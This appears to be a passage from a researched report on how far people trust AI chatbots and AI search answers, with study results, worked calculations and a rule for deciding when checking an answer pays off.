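We can't tell from these figures whether people trust chatbots too much, because 44% is a share of people, not a level of confidence. Someone who thinks a chatbot is right 80% of the time might say they trust it, or might say they don't because 80% isn't good enough for news. To find out whether people are too trusting, researchers have to ask them how confident they are in a particular answer and know whether that answer is right.

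### How often people check

In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 markets, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. The 4% is a share of all respondents, not just chatbot users, and only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news. Dividing 4 by 9 suggests that about 44% of those users always or often click through, though with rounding the share could be anywhere from 37% to 53%. Wanting to verify the news is also a more common reason for clicking through from chatbots than from search engines or social media.

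However, people may overstate how often they check. In May 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). Of these, 81% knew of at least one inaccurate answer they had received in the previous 30 days. About 95% said they check answers some of the time, usually by looking for more information online or reviewing the sources the chatbot gives. Only 14 people said they always check, and 39 said they never do.

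*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) recorded how often people checked a chatbot's citations. The 303 participants asked ChatGPT their own questions, and most participants got answers with numbered citations. They hovered the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%. Hovering showed the web address, so even then they may not have read the page.

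The survey and the experiment are compatible, since a person who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say they check some of the time. Ding and colleagues paid people to think up questions, so little depended on the answers. The same people might check more often before taking a medicine or choosing a retirement date.

### Do links make people more trusting?

Ding and colleagues had each participant ask ten questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, answers came with no citations, one or five. Some participants got links to the top Google results for the text of the answer, and others got links picked at random from earlier participants' questions. The average rating was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five.

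Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their figures don't establish an effect for random citations. After adjustment for differences such as age and education, trust ratings were 0.39 points higher with relevant citations than with none. Random citations scored 0.27 points lower than relevant ones, or about 0.13 points above no citations. Given how widely the ratings varied, that difference is too small to distinguish from no effect. The analysis also treats one person's ten ratings as independent results, although some people rate everything highly, so even the 0.39-point estimate is less certain than it looks.

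*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, run in spring 2024 with 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers that Google's AI had written to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Everyone saw the same text, but some saw it with links, coloured highlighting or other features. Participants rated each answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and Li and Aral averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

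Links raised the score by 0.09 points. When one of the links was broken or led to an irrelevant page, the score was only 0.02 points lower, which could be chance. People spent about six seconds longer on each question when the answer had links, but showed no sign of noticing the bad ones.

Li and Aral conclude that links create trust even when they are invalid, but they replaced only one link per answer. Their result shows that people overlook a single bad link, and an answer with only invented links might not gain as much trust. When Ding and colleagues used random citations, which is closer to that case, most of the gain disappeared.

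Readers can reasonably trust an answer somewhat more if it has links, since the cited pages support most of the claims in AI Overviews. But readers who don't open the links trust answers with bad links just as much.

The AI label made little difference to trust. One group saw the answers formatted as ordinary Google snippets, with a note that AI had not created them, and their trust scores were 0.04 points higher. In one of Li and Aral's checks, a difference at least that large would arise 27% of the time even if the label had no effect. People were somewhat more willing to share the answers with a friend when told AI had not created them, and the evidence for that difference was stronger.

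### Do warnings make people more careful?

A product can also show how sure the model is. Li and Aral tested this with highlighting they added by hand. Green marked statements with valid references, and orange marked claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online. On average, highlighting lowered the trust score by 0.16 points.

Li and Aral describe this as a loss of trust whether the highlighting shows high or low certainty. But answers with only orange highlighting scored 0.34 points below answers with both colours. If the two versions appeared about equally often, nearly all of the drop came from answers with only orange warnings, and answers with both colours left trust almost unchanged. Warnings should affect trust in roughly this way, provided that they mark the right claims.

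Warren and colleagues tested confidence indicators that were unrelated to whether an answer was correct. In June 2025 they showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one question and a chatbot's answer. The question was about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some participants saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one. Many also saw a randomly assigned indicator of high or low confidence.

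Participants rated answers with a high-confidence indicator 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy, and those with a low-confidence indicator 3.62. The indicator contained no information, so even this small effect was a mistake, though participants had no way to know that. A company that displays confidence without first checking that it matches accuracy would mislead its users in the same way.

People also disagree about what such an indicator means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, some of whom took a confidence percentage as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Someone who reads it that way could see an accurate "85%" and check less, even though the figure should prompt them to check.

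### Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

The usual way to compute calibration error is to sort answers into groups by how confident the person was. For each group, researchers take the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy, ignoring whether it is positive or negative. They then average these differences, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |*c*ₖ − *a*ₖ|

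Here *n*ₖ is the number of answers in group *k*, *N* is the total number of answers, *c*ₖ is the group's average confidence and *a*ₖ is its accuracy. Suppose a user is 90% sure of each of 60 answers, and 45 of them (75%) are right. She is 60% sure of each of another 40, and 26 of those (65%) are right. Her confidence differs from her accuracy by 15 points in the first group and 5 in the second, so her calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 points. Subtracting her overall accuracy (71%) from her average confidence (78%) would give only 7 points, because her underconfidence in the second group cancels part of her overconfidence in the first.

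In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) measured the "calibration gap", the difference between users' confidence in a model's answers and the confidence implied by the model's internal probabilities. Users who read the model's ordinary explanations tended to overestimate how accurate its answers were. Longer explanations made users more confident but were no more accurate. The gap narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, so users are overconfident partly because the ordinary explanations don't convey the model's uncertainty.

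The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a 2026 experiment in which Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro asked people about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Without AI, participants got 27% of the answers right and were 30% confident on average. With access to AI advice, their accuracy fell to 9% and their confidence rose to 76%, which widened the gap between the two from 3 percentage points to 67.

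The share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%. If the published rates are shares of all the questions, wrong answers rose from 29% to 88%. Most of that increase came from questions on which people would otherwise have said they didn't know.

The researchers chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that was usually wrong on these questions, to rule out the possibility that participants were sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. These numbers therefore don't estimate how chatbots affect people's accuracy in general. But whether it is sensible to delegate depends on what a person knows at the time, and someone who has had mostly good answers from chatbots has no obvious reason to expect one to fail on football shirts. The experiment shows that people carry trust over to questions where the model doesn't deserve it, but it can't measure how often they meet such questions.

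### Following wrong advice

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) varied whether the AI was right, which makes their results more useful for judging trust. Across three experiments, 1,372 people tried to solve puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

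In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a version of ChatGPT on the same page. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short, confident explanation. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

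The 79.8% covers only the puzzles on which participants consulted the AI, so it does not mean that four in five people will believe anything a chatbot tells them. When the other puzzles are included, participants adopted the AI's wrong answer about 42% of the time. Some would have made the same mistake without help, because the wrong answers were the ones that people tend to reach by themselves. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong.

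The change in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Participants got 45.8% right when they worked alone, 71.0% when the AI was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and correct advice raised it by about 25.

Access to the AI also raised participants' average confidence from 65% to 77%, although the AI was wrong about half the time. Participants working alone were already overconfident by about 20 percentage points, and access increased this to about 26. Those who got more wrong advice were not significantly less confident than the others.

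Shaw and Nave call this behaviour, adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, "cognitive surrender". It became less common when people had a reason to be careful and could see their mistakes. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they consulted and followed the other 58%, while the group without pay or feedback rejected only 20%.

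Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents Shaw and Nave's broader theory that AI is a third mode of thinking, as influential in today's decisions as intuition and deliberation, but seven puzzles can't establish that. The puzzles also differ from most questions people ask a chatbot, such as when a pension age changed, because anyone with time and care can work out the answer by reasoning alone and catch the error.

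### Is it a mistake to rely on AI?

Anyone who relies on a source that is usually right will sometimes follow wrong advice. Whether people rely on AI too much depends on how often it is wrong and how well they would do without it.

Shaw and Nave's figures allow a rough test. If the AI is right with probability *q*, people with access to it score this percentage on average:

71.0*q* + 31.5(1 − *q*)

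People with access to the AI do better than people working alone when their average score exceeds 45.8, which happens when *q*, the share of the time the AI is right, is above 14.3/39.5, or about 36%. In the experiment, the AI was right about half the time, and people with access to it did score about five points higher than people without it.

The break-even point is different for people who do better by themselves, as the third experiment shows:

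| Participants | Right without AI | Right when AI is correct | Right when AI is wrong | AI accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

Paying people and giving them feedback made them better at rejecting wrong advice, but it improved their unaided performance even more, so the AI had to be more accurate to help them. With an AI that was right about half the time, this group scored 63.3%, about the same as without it. Experts also do better unaided, so they probably need a more accurate chatbot than beginners do to benefit from it.

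Current products are well above these thresholds on many questions. AI Overviews, for example, got 91% of short factual questions right in February 2026. If Shaw and Nave's first group had used an AI that was right 90% of the time and otherwise behaved the same way, they would have scored about 67%. That is 21 points better than working alone, but 23 points worse than copying every answer. By this measure they would have relied on the AI too little, mainly because they did not use it on nearly half of the puzzles.

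This calculation has limits. People would probably consult a more accurate AI more often, and a break-even point for logic puzzles doesn't apply to medicine or politics. The calculation also counts only right answers, so a confident mistake counts as no worse than "I don't know", as it does in most of the tests developers use.

If each wrong answer in the film experiment lost a point, people without AI would score about −2 per 100 questions, and people with it about −79. That is a drop of about 77 points, compared with 18 points when only accuracy is measured. The larger figure better reflects the harm to someone who, without AI, would have admitted not knowing and looked the fact up elsewhere.

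### Can people tell which answers are wrong?

Even when relying on AI helps on average, people would do better still if they could recognise its wrong answers. Warren and colleagues used screenshots to test whether they can. The wrong answers contained serious errors. One recommended watering a snake plant every day, although it needs to dry out between waterings, and another gave a starting dose of labetalol five times too high.

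Participants rated the correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and the wrong ones 3.63. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen correct answer would have had about a 55% chance of being rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, compared with 50% for guessing. A randomly assigned "high confidence" indicator raised an answer's rating about as much as being correct did.

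Accuracy did affect people's trust once they knew whether the answer was right. After Warren and colleagues told them, trust in the chatbot rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale among those who had seen a correct answer and a confidence indicator, and fell by 1.42 points among those who had seen a wrong one.

The experiment probably understates how well people do with their own questions. Participants hadn't chosen the subject, might never have owned a snake plant and had no particular reason to look anything up. But people often turn to a chatbot because they don't know the subject, so they are in a similar position.

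Participants rated medical answers lower than answers about gardening or physics, but they marked down correct and incorrect ones by about the same amount, so their extra caution didn't help them tell which answers were wrong. General wariness could make someone hesitate before taking any dose a chatbot suggests, but it wouldn't help them notice that a particular dose is five times too high.

Shaw and Nave's participants were somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but not enough to protect them. If an AI gave 1,000 answers and 100 were wrong, people with the same judgement would accept about 834 of the 900 correct answers and 80 of the wrong ones. Of the answers they accepted, 8.7% would be wrong, compared with 10% if they accepted every answer, and they would reject 66 correct answers. With the judgement of the group that had pay and feedback, the error rate would fall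 to 6.5%.

People rarely get such feedback when they look something up. If a chatbot tells the woman planning her retirement that her pension age is 66, she may not discover the error until her first payment doesn't arrive.

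## How does AI search compare with other ways of looking things up?

If the woman planning her retirement had not asked a chatbot, she might have found the right pension age on the government's page or the wrong one in the older Which? article. To judge whether she should have asked the chatbot, we need to compare its error rate with that of the alternatives, but most audits, including NewsGuard's monitor of false claims, measure only the AI tools.

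People once asked the same question about Wikipedia. In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked experts to review science articles from Wikipedia and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. They found mistakes in both, though more in Wikipedia, and Britannica disputed the method. Wikipedia's mistakes would have looked worse without the comparison to an encyclopedia people already trusted.

### False stories in answers and in links

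NPR and NewsGuard compared AI tools with ordinary search results in July 2026. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one worded as if the story were true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so one of the questions was why Ukraine had bombed it.

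NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR entered the same questions into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, and collected the first page of links from each. It also collected AI summaries from the first three, since Yandex rarely produced any.

NPR checked whether each answer began by directly correcting the story, accurately analysed the claim or its sources at any point, and reached the right conclusion. It classed answers that did all three as debunkings, those that did none as complete failures, and the rest as "muddled". The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. All six chatbots rejected the premise of the monastery question, as did Google's AI Overview.

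A page of links has no conclusion to grade, so it needs a different test. NPR counted a page as a failure if its only relevant links repeated the false story uncritically, and a chatbot answer or AI summary as a failure if it did not challenge the story at all. By this measure, chatbots failed least often, followed by pages of links and then AI summaries.

Both standards were lenient. A page of search results passed if it had a single good link, even at the bottom, and a link could count as relevant if it only gave broader context. Someone who opened only the first result might still have believed the story. An answer could avoid complete failure with a late caveat. When the researchers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Meta AI didn't mention until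 the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. It is hard to know which standard was more lenient, so a small difference between links and answers would mean little.

The choice of search engines may also have affected the comparison. Yandex counted only toward the results for links, and could have made them look worse on Russian stories. Google's summaries debunked the stories most of the time, Bing's usually failed to, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. The finding that summaries did worse than links is therefore a weak guide to Google's summaries, which appeared for 27 of the 30 questions. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result rests on 14 summaries at most.

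AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the links did, so chatbots probably did better because they assessed what they found. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, for example, ChatGPT pointed out that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he now prefers to start with AI tools on subjects outside his expertise. They have found him corrections that existed only in Turkish, which he would probably have missed in an English search.

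Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare. The second point is fair, and means that the experiment can't show how often ordinary searches mislead people. But the products were all asked the same questions, so the rarity of those questions doesn't explain the differences between products. Few people use the links. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), a study of a panel's browsing records, found that people clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of visits to AI Overviews.

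### Do people learn as much?

NPR graded what was on the screen, which may differ from what a reader learns from it. Several experiments have instead tested the readers, randomly assigning each a chatbot or a search engine.

The largest of these on politics comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues first surveyed 2,499 people just after the 2024 general election for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). They estimate that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look up information relevant to their vote.

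In the main trial, 1,147 other UK residents rated how far they agreed with 16 statements, half of them false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid policy. They then researched two of the four topics with either a search engine or one of three chatbot models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again.

Research made people more inclined to believe the true statements and less inclined to believe the false ones, and chatbot users and search users improved by nearly the same amount. In the study's statistical model, research had an effect of 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02. Chatbot users were slightly faster, averaging 17.9 minutes compared with 19.8 for search users.

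Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots increase knowledge as much as search does, but their data support this less firmly than they suggest. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13, so the true difference could be as large as half of the average benefit in favour of chatbots, or a third of it in favour of search. The researchers had decided in advance to treat anything between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. They count it as support for no difference that their interval covers this whole range, but the usual test of equivalence requires the interval to fit inside the range.

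Looking things up also moved people's opinions somewhat towards the progressive side, by about the same amount in both groups. If chatbots' left lean had a strong effect on users, the chatbot group should have moved further. In a separate trial with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction measurably changed what people believed afterwards, compared with ordinary GPT-4o.

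The sessions were short, the models are now old, and the trial did not cover the newest chatbots of the time, which could search the web. Some of the search engine users may also have read AI summaries. The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* adds that the institute's other research suggests AI models are becoming more persuasive, so newer ones might have a stronger effect.

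An American study had a similar result. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, ran two nationally representative survey experiments, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no outside help, and about as much as people who used Google.

Chatbots did worse than web search when people had to use what they had learned. In seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total, Melumad and Yun (2025, *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*) found that people who learn from a model's summary risk developing shallower knowledge than people who learn from web links, even when the core facts are the same. Their explanation is that someone with a list of links has to find, compare and combine the sources, while someone reading a summary does not.

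In one experiment, 1,501 evaluators read advice that participants had written after using one tool or the other. According to infoDOCKET, the evaluators did not know which tool each writer had used, but they rated advice based on a model's answers as less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

These findings are compatible with those of Luettgau and colleagues, because that study only asked people to agree or disagree with statements. The woman with the pension question might learn equally well from either tool that the age is rising, but understand the timetable better after reading a guide to it. That would help if her younger sister asked how the change affects someone her age. PsyPost points out that Melumad and Yun paid their participants the same however good their advice was. People with more at stake might ask the chatbot further questions or open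 its sources, which could narrow the gap.

### Faster, until the tool is wrong

People in the political trials saved only a couple of minutes, but a chatbot can save much more time on a question that would otherwise take several searches and some arithmetic. In a spring 2023 experiment reported in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 Americans to choose delivery vehicles. In each of five tasks, participants had to pick the car with more cargo space for its length. Some used a search engine built on Bing, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered from the model's memory and gave no sources.

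People using the GPT-3.5 tool took an average of 1.6 minutes per task, while people using links took 3.4 minutes. On the first four tasks, people using the tool chose correctly 95% of the time and people using links did so 92% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers had picked the fifth task because GPT-3.5 tended to get it wrong. It often gave the cargo space of a Toyota 4Runner with the rear seats up, when the task called for the space with them down. Only 47% of people using the tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using links.

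How well the 51 people with the GPT-3.5 tool did depended on how they asked. Thirty of them sent a single query, and 23 of these got a wrong answer and followed it. Most of the 23 had copied the question straight into the tool, while most of the seven who got a correct answer had put it in their own words. The 11 people who sent four or more queries, in effect looking up one measurement at a time, all chose correctly. Nobody who got a wrong answer asked again. Afterwards, people rated the two tools about equally reliable, but they rated the experience of using the GPT-3.5 tool 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for links.

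The 47% comes from one task chosen to trip up the model, so its importance depends on how often such errors occur. If one task in ten were like the fifth and the rest like the first four, people with the tool would choose correctly about 90.5% of the time and people with links about 92.4%. People with the tool would be about two percentage points less accurate but finish in half the time. That trade-off may be acceptable for choosing between two similar cars, but not for working out a dose of medicine.

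In a second experiment, with 120 people and the older GPT-3, the researchers coloured each measurement according to the probability the model had given it. When the model's first answer to the hard task was unreliable, 26% of people chose correctly without colours, 53% with doubtful figures marked red, and 58% with the other figures also marked green. The colours prompted people to ask again, which worked because the researchers had supplied the model with the correct measurements for every query on that task except the first. Ordinary chatbots often repeat the same mistake, in which case a second query would help less.

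Testing a chatbot by itself can give a poor idea of how well people will do with it. Bean and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 that people who used chatbots for medical decisions did far worse than the chatbots did alone. One likely reason is that a person with a headache may not know which details to mention, whereas a written test case already includes the ones that matter.

### Encyclopedias, newspapers, official pages and experts

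Experiments like these mostly compare AI search with web search. Comparisons with other sources rely more on how those sources work than on measured error rates.

The government's page is the authority on a question such as the pension age, so an AI search tool can at best match its accuracy. The tool may still be more useful to someone who doesn't know the official term for what they need. But the government wants people to approve of its policies, so its page is a weaker source on whether raising the age is fair. Chinese government pages about Taiwan are a more extreme example of this conflict of interest.

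Newspapers and encyclopedias make mistakes too, but they can correct them for everyone. When an editor fixes a date on Wikipedia, every later reader sees the new date, and the article's public history shows who changed it and when. A chatbot writes a new answer for each person, and its maker can fix the search that someone complained about, as Microsoft did for NPR, but leave similar searches unchanged. Web pages can also stay uncorrected, because nothing forces a publisher to update an old page such as the Which? article. A good AI search tool could check the date and choose a newer page.

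A news article usually names its author and publisher, so readers know whom to complain to. A doctor or financial adviser can also face a professional regulator. Google's help page warns that AI Overviews make mistakes, but readers have to find them. A human expert can also ask for missing details, such as the woman's date of birth. But advisers can be expensive and slow to reach, and for many everyday questions the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a quick search or a guess.

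AI search can also make disagreement harder to see. Wikipedia gave conflicting dates for Bob Marley's museum, which a careful reader could notice, whereas Google's AI Overview gave only the wrong one. Aral and colleagues found that AI search results were less varied than ordinary ones in every category of question they studied. They also cite experiments in which people asked for and read a narrower range of views when they used a language model. Less variety helps when only one answer is right, but on a question such as whether to raise the pension age, it can hide disagreement among informed people.

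### What AI search does to its sources

AI search tools depend on the newspapers, encyclopedias and other sites that they compete with for readers. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) measured how many readers those sites lose. In January and February 2026, 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension on their desktop computers for up to two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual. More than 95% of both groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

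Google produced an AI Overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search when they saw the overview and 0.61 times when the extension hid it, a 38% reduction. With the overview, 72% of searches led to no outside click, compared with 54% without it. The two groups behaved about the same on searches where Google produced no overview, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. PPC Land reports that a revision in June put the drop in clicks at 39.8%.

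The 38% applies only to searches with an AI Overview. Across all searches, the published averages imply a fall of about 16%. Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. Overviews lower down had no measurable effect, though Google may place them there for different kinds of questions.

People who saw AI Overviews were no more satisfied with their searches than people who didn't. Sites got fewer visits, and those visits were no better. According to *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, an account of the updated study from the Indian School of Business, people who clicked through after seeing an overview spent about as long on the site as other visitors did.

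This seems to conflict with Spatharioti and colleagues' finding that people strongly preferred an AI tool to links. But their participants had to look up four measurements and divide them, which is tedious with links, whereas ordinary Google searches are often simple. Agarwal and Sen did not test whether people found correct answers, so overviews could have made people better or worse informed without changing their satisfaction.

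For a third group of 295 people, an extension redirected all Google searches to AI Mode. Many of them uninstalled the extension or found ways around it. Those who stayed clicked through to websites much less often than people using ordinary Google, but they may have been the people who liked AI Mode most.

Wikipedia offers a longer record because it publishes how many visits each article gets from search engines. Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France until 2025 at the earliest. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) therefore compared about 500,000 English articles with their German versions, and about 530,000 with their French versions. The table shows the average monthly visits per article from search engines.

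| Wikipedia edition | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, articles matched with German | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English, articles matched with French | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

Search visits to Wikipedia fell in every edition, including those whose readers mostly had no AI Overviews. English visits dropped to 84.3% of their earlier level and German visits to 89.2%, so English fell by about 5.5% relative to German. It fell by about 4.8% relative to French. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan attribute these differences to AI Overviews and estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million search visits a month. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 15% from the same study, which the October 2026 version replaces.

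Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google showed overviews on only some searches, so the effect on searches that did show one was probably much larger than 5%. But the comparison assumes that nothing else changed English traffic differently from German and French traffic after May 2024. If Americans took up ChatGPT faster than Europeans that year, some of the loss would be due to ChatGPT rather than overviews. The researchers found that their result holds if such differences were up to about 40% as large as the biggest one before May 2024 for German, and 35% for French, which is a fairly small margin.

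For many other sites, lost visits mean lost income. Xu and colleagues found display advertising on at least half of the pages that AI Overviews cite. They also report a survey of premium publishers in which the typical publisher's visits from Google fell by 10% in a year. One travel blog they mention, The Planet D, closed after losing 90% of its traffic. Such reports are weaker evidence than the field experiment, because individual publishers can't easily separate the effect of AI summaries from changes in Google's ranking or in readers' tastes.

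AI Overviews may have increased participation on Reddit. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research that found more comments and commenters in Reddit communities after exposure to the overviews. They suggest that overviews often link to Reddit, which seldom appears near the top of ordinary search results.

Wikipedia carries no advertising, but it depends on volunteers, and earlier research suggests that they contribute more when more people read their work. If fewer readers led to fewer edits, AI search tools would eventually have worse articles to draw on. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured only the lost visits, so it is still unclear whether the articles have become worse.

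## When should a user rely on an answer, and when check it?

Whether a user should check an answer depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and how easily and reliably the user can find the error. The woman planning her retirement could avoid nine months without a pension by spending two minutes on the government's website. If she also spent two minutes checking every answer about films and recipes, she would lose most of the time the chatbot saves her.

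### When a check pays for itself

Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one, *c* the cost of checking and *d* the chance that checking catches an error. Someone who doesn't check can expect to lose (1 − *p*) × *L*. Someone who checks pays *c* every time and still suffers the loss when the check misses an error, so they can expect to lose *c* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

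(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches 90% of errors. AI Overviews got 91% of short factual questions right in February 2026. At that accuracy, a check has an 8.1% chance (0.09 × 0.9) of catching an error, so it saves time on average if a mistake would waste more than about 25 minutes (2/0.081). In Forum AI's test, only about 64% of chatbots' answers about elections were free of factual errors. A check would then have a 32.4% chance of catching an error and would save time on average if a mistake would waste more than about six minutes.

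Even a very reliable answer needs checking when an error would cause a large loss. At *p* = 0.99 the break-even loss is still under four hours, and nine months of pension is worth far more than that.

The 90% is an assumption, and an experiment suggests that people can do much worse. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 US adults answered hard two-choice questions using replies from a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. When a wrong reply came with links, people who opened at least one ended up with the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who opened none. Across right and wrong replies, those who opened links took about a minute longer. On these figures, a check catches only about 13 more errors per 100 wrong answers, and the break-even loss at *p* = 0.91 is about an hour and a half.

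Participants chose whether to open the links, so other differences between those who did and those who didn't may explain part of the gap. The researchers also picked questions that most people get wrong. Looking up a pension age on an official page is much easier than answering those, and 90% is probably close for that task.

A check can also turn someone away from a right answer, and the rule doesn't include that risk. If that happened with 5% of right answers, and each time lost as much time as accepting a wrong one, the break-even loss in the first example would rise from 25 minutes to 56. But good sources can also help people accept a right answer. When the fictional chatbot was right, people who opened its links agreed with it more often than people who didn't.

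### Why published error rates are only rough guides

A published error rate is an average over the questions the testers used, and it depends on the form of the answer as well as the subject. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models answering from memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right option on 90.5% of multiple-choice questions. On questions requiring a written answer, it scored 0.447 out of 1 for correctness, and no model scored above 0.451.

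The score for written answers combines factual agreement with an expert's answer and similarity in meaning, so 0.447 doesn't mean that 55% of the answers were false. But a user who used 90.5% as *p* for a written legal answer would be far too confident. Only about half of the laws and rulings the models cited were correct. The models whose answers addressed the question most directly also tended to be less accurate, so a relevant answer isn't necessarily reliable.

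Since people are poor at spotting wrong answers by reading them, they may do better to judge the question.

### Signs of a risky question

A fact that may have changed recently is one of the clearest cases for checking an answer, even when the chatbot searches the web. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, using its own web search, was right on 93.5% of the plain questions it answered. But in August 2026, after running one search and opening none of the 18 results, it confirmed that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over.

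Luna relied on search-result snippets without opening a page in 53.6% of its searches. In a controlled test of seven model set-ups, answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page, and 1.3% of the time when it cited a page it had opened. The risk was highest for sports transfers, where the open models named the player's former club in 20.2% of answers based on snippets alone.

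An answer also needs checking if the question contains a false assumption, though the user may not know that it does. *Can you trust AI?* (Laughlin) describes a Which? test from September 2025 in which researchers asked how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance. The actual allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free British savings accounts, was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. Models that reason step by step are only slightly better at this. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) found that such models failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of false assumptions.

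Answers about local rules are risky because they can be right for one place but wrong for the user's. The tools in the Which? test often missed differences between the parts of the UK. Answers about rare facts and topics with few reliable pages are also risky, and an answer about contested politics can be one-sided even if every fact in it is right.

The same sign matters more or less depending on what the user plans to do with the answer:

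| Question | Warning sign | Cost of a mistake | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed a famous old film? | None | Brief embarrassment | Rely on the answer |
| Who runs PayPal, for a pub quiz? | Recent change | One point | Rely on the answer |
| Who runs PayPal, for a printed invitation? | Recent change | A reprint | Check the company's current leadership page |
| When can I draw my state pension? | Recent change, depends on birth date | Months of income | Use the government's website |
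| What dose of this medicine should I take? | Depends on the patient | Serious harm | Ask a doctor or pharmacist |
| Should the pension age rise? | Contested politics | A one-sided view | Read someone who disagrees |

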